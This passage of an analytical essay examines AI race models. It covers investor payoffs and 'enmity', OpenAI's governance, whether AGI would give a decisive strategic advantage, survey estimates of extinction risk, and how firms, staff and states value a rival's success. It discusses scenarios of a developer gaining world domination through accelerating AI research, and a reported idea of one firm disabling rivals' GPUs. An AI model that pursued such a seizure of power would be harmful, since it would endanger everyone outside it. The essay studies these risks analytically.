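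Removing a cap on returns raises the value of winning. Suppose an investor gets 0 after a disaster, 40 through its other holdings if a rival wins, and at most 100 if OpenAI wins. The investor's enmity is (100 − 40)/100, or 0.6. If removing the cap makes an OpenAI win worth 1,000, enmity rises to 0.96, even though the other two payoffs stay the same. These numbers are illustrative, but competition for funding did lead OpenAI to accept terms that changed its investors' payoffs in this direction.

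OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also gave OpenAI a financial reason to achieve AGI, beyond whatever the technology would earn. Under the agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI was achieved. Willison records that the clause appeared to end in April 2026.

Investors don't have sole control of OpenAI. Its non-profit foundation owns about a quarter of the company. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also consider interests other than its shareholders', but according to Mint, the board decides how much weight to give those other interests. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI.

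One of those two is Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026. The appointment could reflect real concern about safety, but OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required it to add such a director within a year, and the people behind the campaign site suspect a public relations motive. In the delegation models, a milder leader changes a race by making the decisions, but one director among 11 can't make them alone.

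The article in Mint gives more weight to OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. This is poor evidence about payoffs. Anyone who discounts a company's promises because they are easy to make should discount the removal of a word just as much.

### Does first place bring a decisive advantage?

Many race models assume a huge prize because they assume the first developer of AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Nick Bostrom's definition of this as enough of a lead "to achieve complete world domination". They dispute that AGI would provide such an advantage, but first set out the case that it would. AGI could automate most labour, and large numbers of AGI systems could speed up science and economic growth. The resulting wealth and technology would bring military superiority. If AI also sped up AI research,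 each advance could speed up the next, turning a small lead into an enormous one.

Anthropic illustrates a normal pace with a ninefold yearly increase in effective computing power, which combines more computing with more efficient methods. Doubling that pace would fit two years of growth into one, making the yearly increase 81-fold.

At the normal pace of progress, a developer that is six months ahead has three times its rival's effective computing power. If the leader's pace doubles when it reaches AGI, and the rival's doubles when it gets there six months later, the ratio rises to nine and stays there. Even a ninefold advantage may not be enough to disarm a state with nuclear weapons. But if each advance makes the next one faster, the ratio keeps growing after the rival reaches AGI. The strongest case for a decisive advantage therefore depends on progress continuing to accelerate for some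 time, and on the leader turning its research into military power before others can respond.

Theft and sabotage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasise, could shorten the lead or end it. They also explain that if nobody gains a decisive advantage, the losers could catch up and the winner couldn't dominate them, so losing would be much less frightening. They would hesitate to call such a competition a race because, like competition for the highest GDP, it would have no finishing line. In the models, the lack of a decisive advantage would raise the value of a rival's safe success and lower enmity.

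The prize is also tied to the danger, because the prospect of a decisive advantage creates the risks of war and a seizure of power that Katzke and Futerman describe. A modeller who assumes a larger prize should therefore usually assume a higher risk of disaster too. Raising only the prize can make racing look more attractive than it would if the risk rose as well.

So far, commercial leads in AI have not lasted. DT Next reports that OpenAI once had a reputation for being years ahead, but by April 2026 its annualised revenue was $24 billion, less than Anthropic's. Both companies' revenue had grown rapidly, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can profit from progress even when their rivals progress too. It also counts against treating second place as worthless in today's market. It is weak evidence about what would happen after AGI, because people who think AGI would give its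 developer a decisive advantage expect it to break the current pattern.

Developers act on the prize they expect, so their beliefs about it matter even if they are wrong. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI systems run on. Altman evidently thought the idea of one company disabling all the others was worth discussing, though describing it doesn't mean he supported it.

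### Surveys of catastrophic risk

Surveys could help estimate the probability of disaster, but they can't show how bad a disaster would be for a particular developer. Roussel and colleagues summarise several surveys in defence of their 15 percent figure. The median forecast for human extinction was around 5 percent. Among more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a comparably severe disaster. An earlier survey put the combined chance of bad and extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent.

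These figures differ partly because they describe different outcomes. A modeller who counts only extinction would choose a number near 5 percent, while one who counts every very bad outcome might choose 31 percent. Roussel and colleagues' figure of 15 percent lies between these two, and they acknowledge that the surveys are very uncertain.

Modeling a developer's decision to pause also requires an estimate of how much pausing would reduce the risk of disaster, but the surveys provide estimates of the overall risk. A respondent who gives a 10 percent chance of disaster is describing the future they expect, which already includes some mixture of racing and restraint. If racing carries a 15 percent risk and pausing a 10 percent risk, pausing removes 5 percentage points. The model of Roussel and colleagues assumes that pausing removes all 15.

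In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. The Future of Life Institute found that 64 percent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and employs two of Roussel's co-authors, but Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported its finding. People who favour a general ban may still want their own country to race if others do, and the quoted results don't separate the two attitudes.

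### Firms, executives, staff and states

It is reasonable to assume that a disaster would cost investors only future profits, since their contracts entitle them to nothing else. This assumption is harder to defend for a whole company. Its executives would expect to die in an extinction, and several have publicly called extinction a serious risk, so their payoffs probably include a loss beyond profits. They may also value being first for its own sake, which would not appear in any contract or financial statement. A model of a company controlled by its founders therefore needs different payoffs from a model of one controlled by its shareholders.

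AI companies probably don't regard a rival's safe success as no better than disaster, which is one extreme assumption a model can make. Several of them can prosper at once, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have at some point promised to help or match a careful competitor. The opposite assumption, that a company doesn't care who wins, fits poorly with how both have since treated their more demanding promises. The evidence is too weak to favor any particular value of enmity between these extremes.

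Staff share in the company's profits if they own its stock, but they would also suffer in a disaster. Their payoffs matter if they can see the danger and act on it. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Staff don't all want restraint, though. The forum post defending Anthropic's new policy shows that someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously can still favour a weaker commitment to pause.

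The evidence is thinnest for states, although many race models are about them. The American government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and called victory "imperative" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). A government could write this because it wants to dominate, because it fears domination or because the phrase is popular at home. Public opinion might restrain an elected government, but polls don't measure how officials would weigh a risk of disaster against a rival's victory. Whether a model sets a state's enmity at 0.9, as Emery-Xu and colleagues do, or at 0.2, the value is therefore still an assumption.
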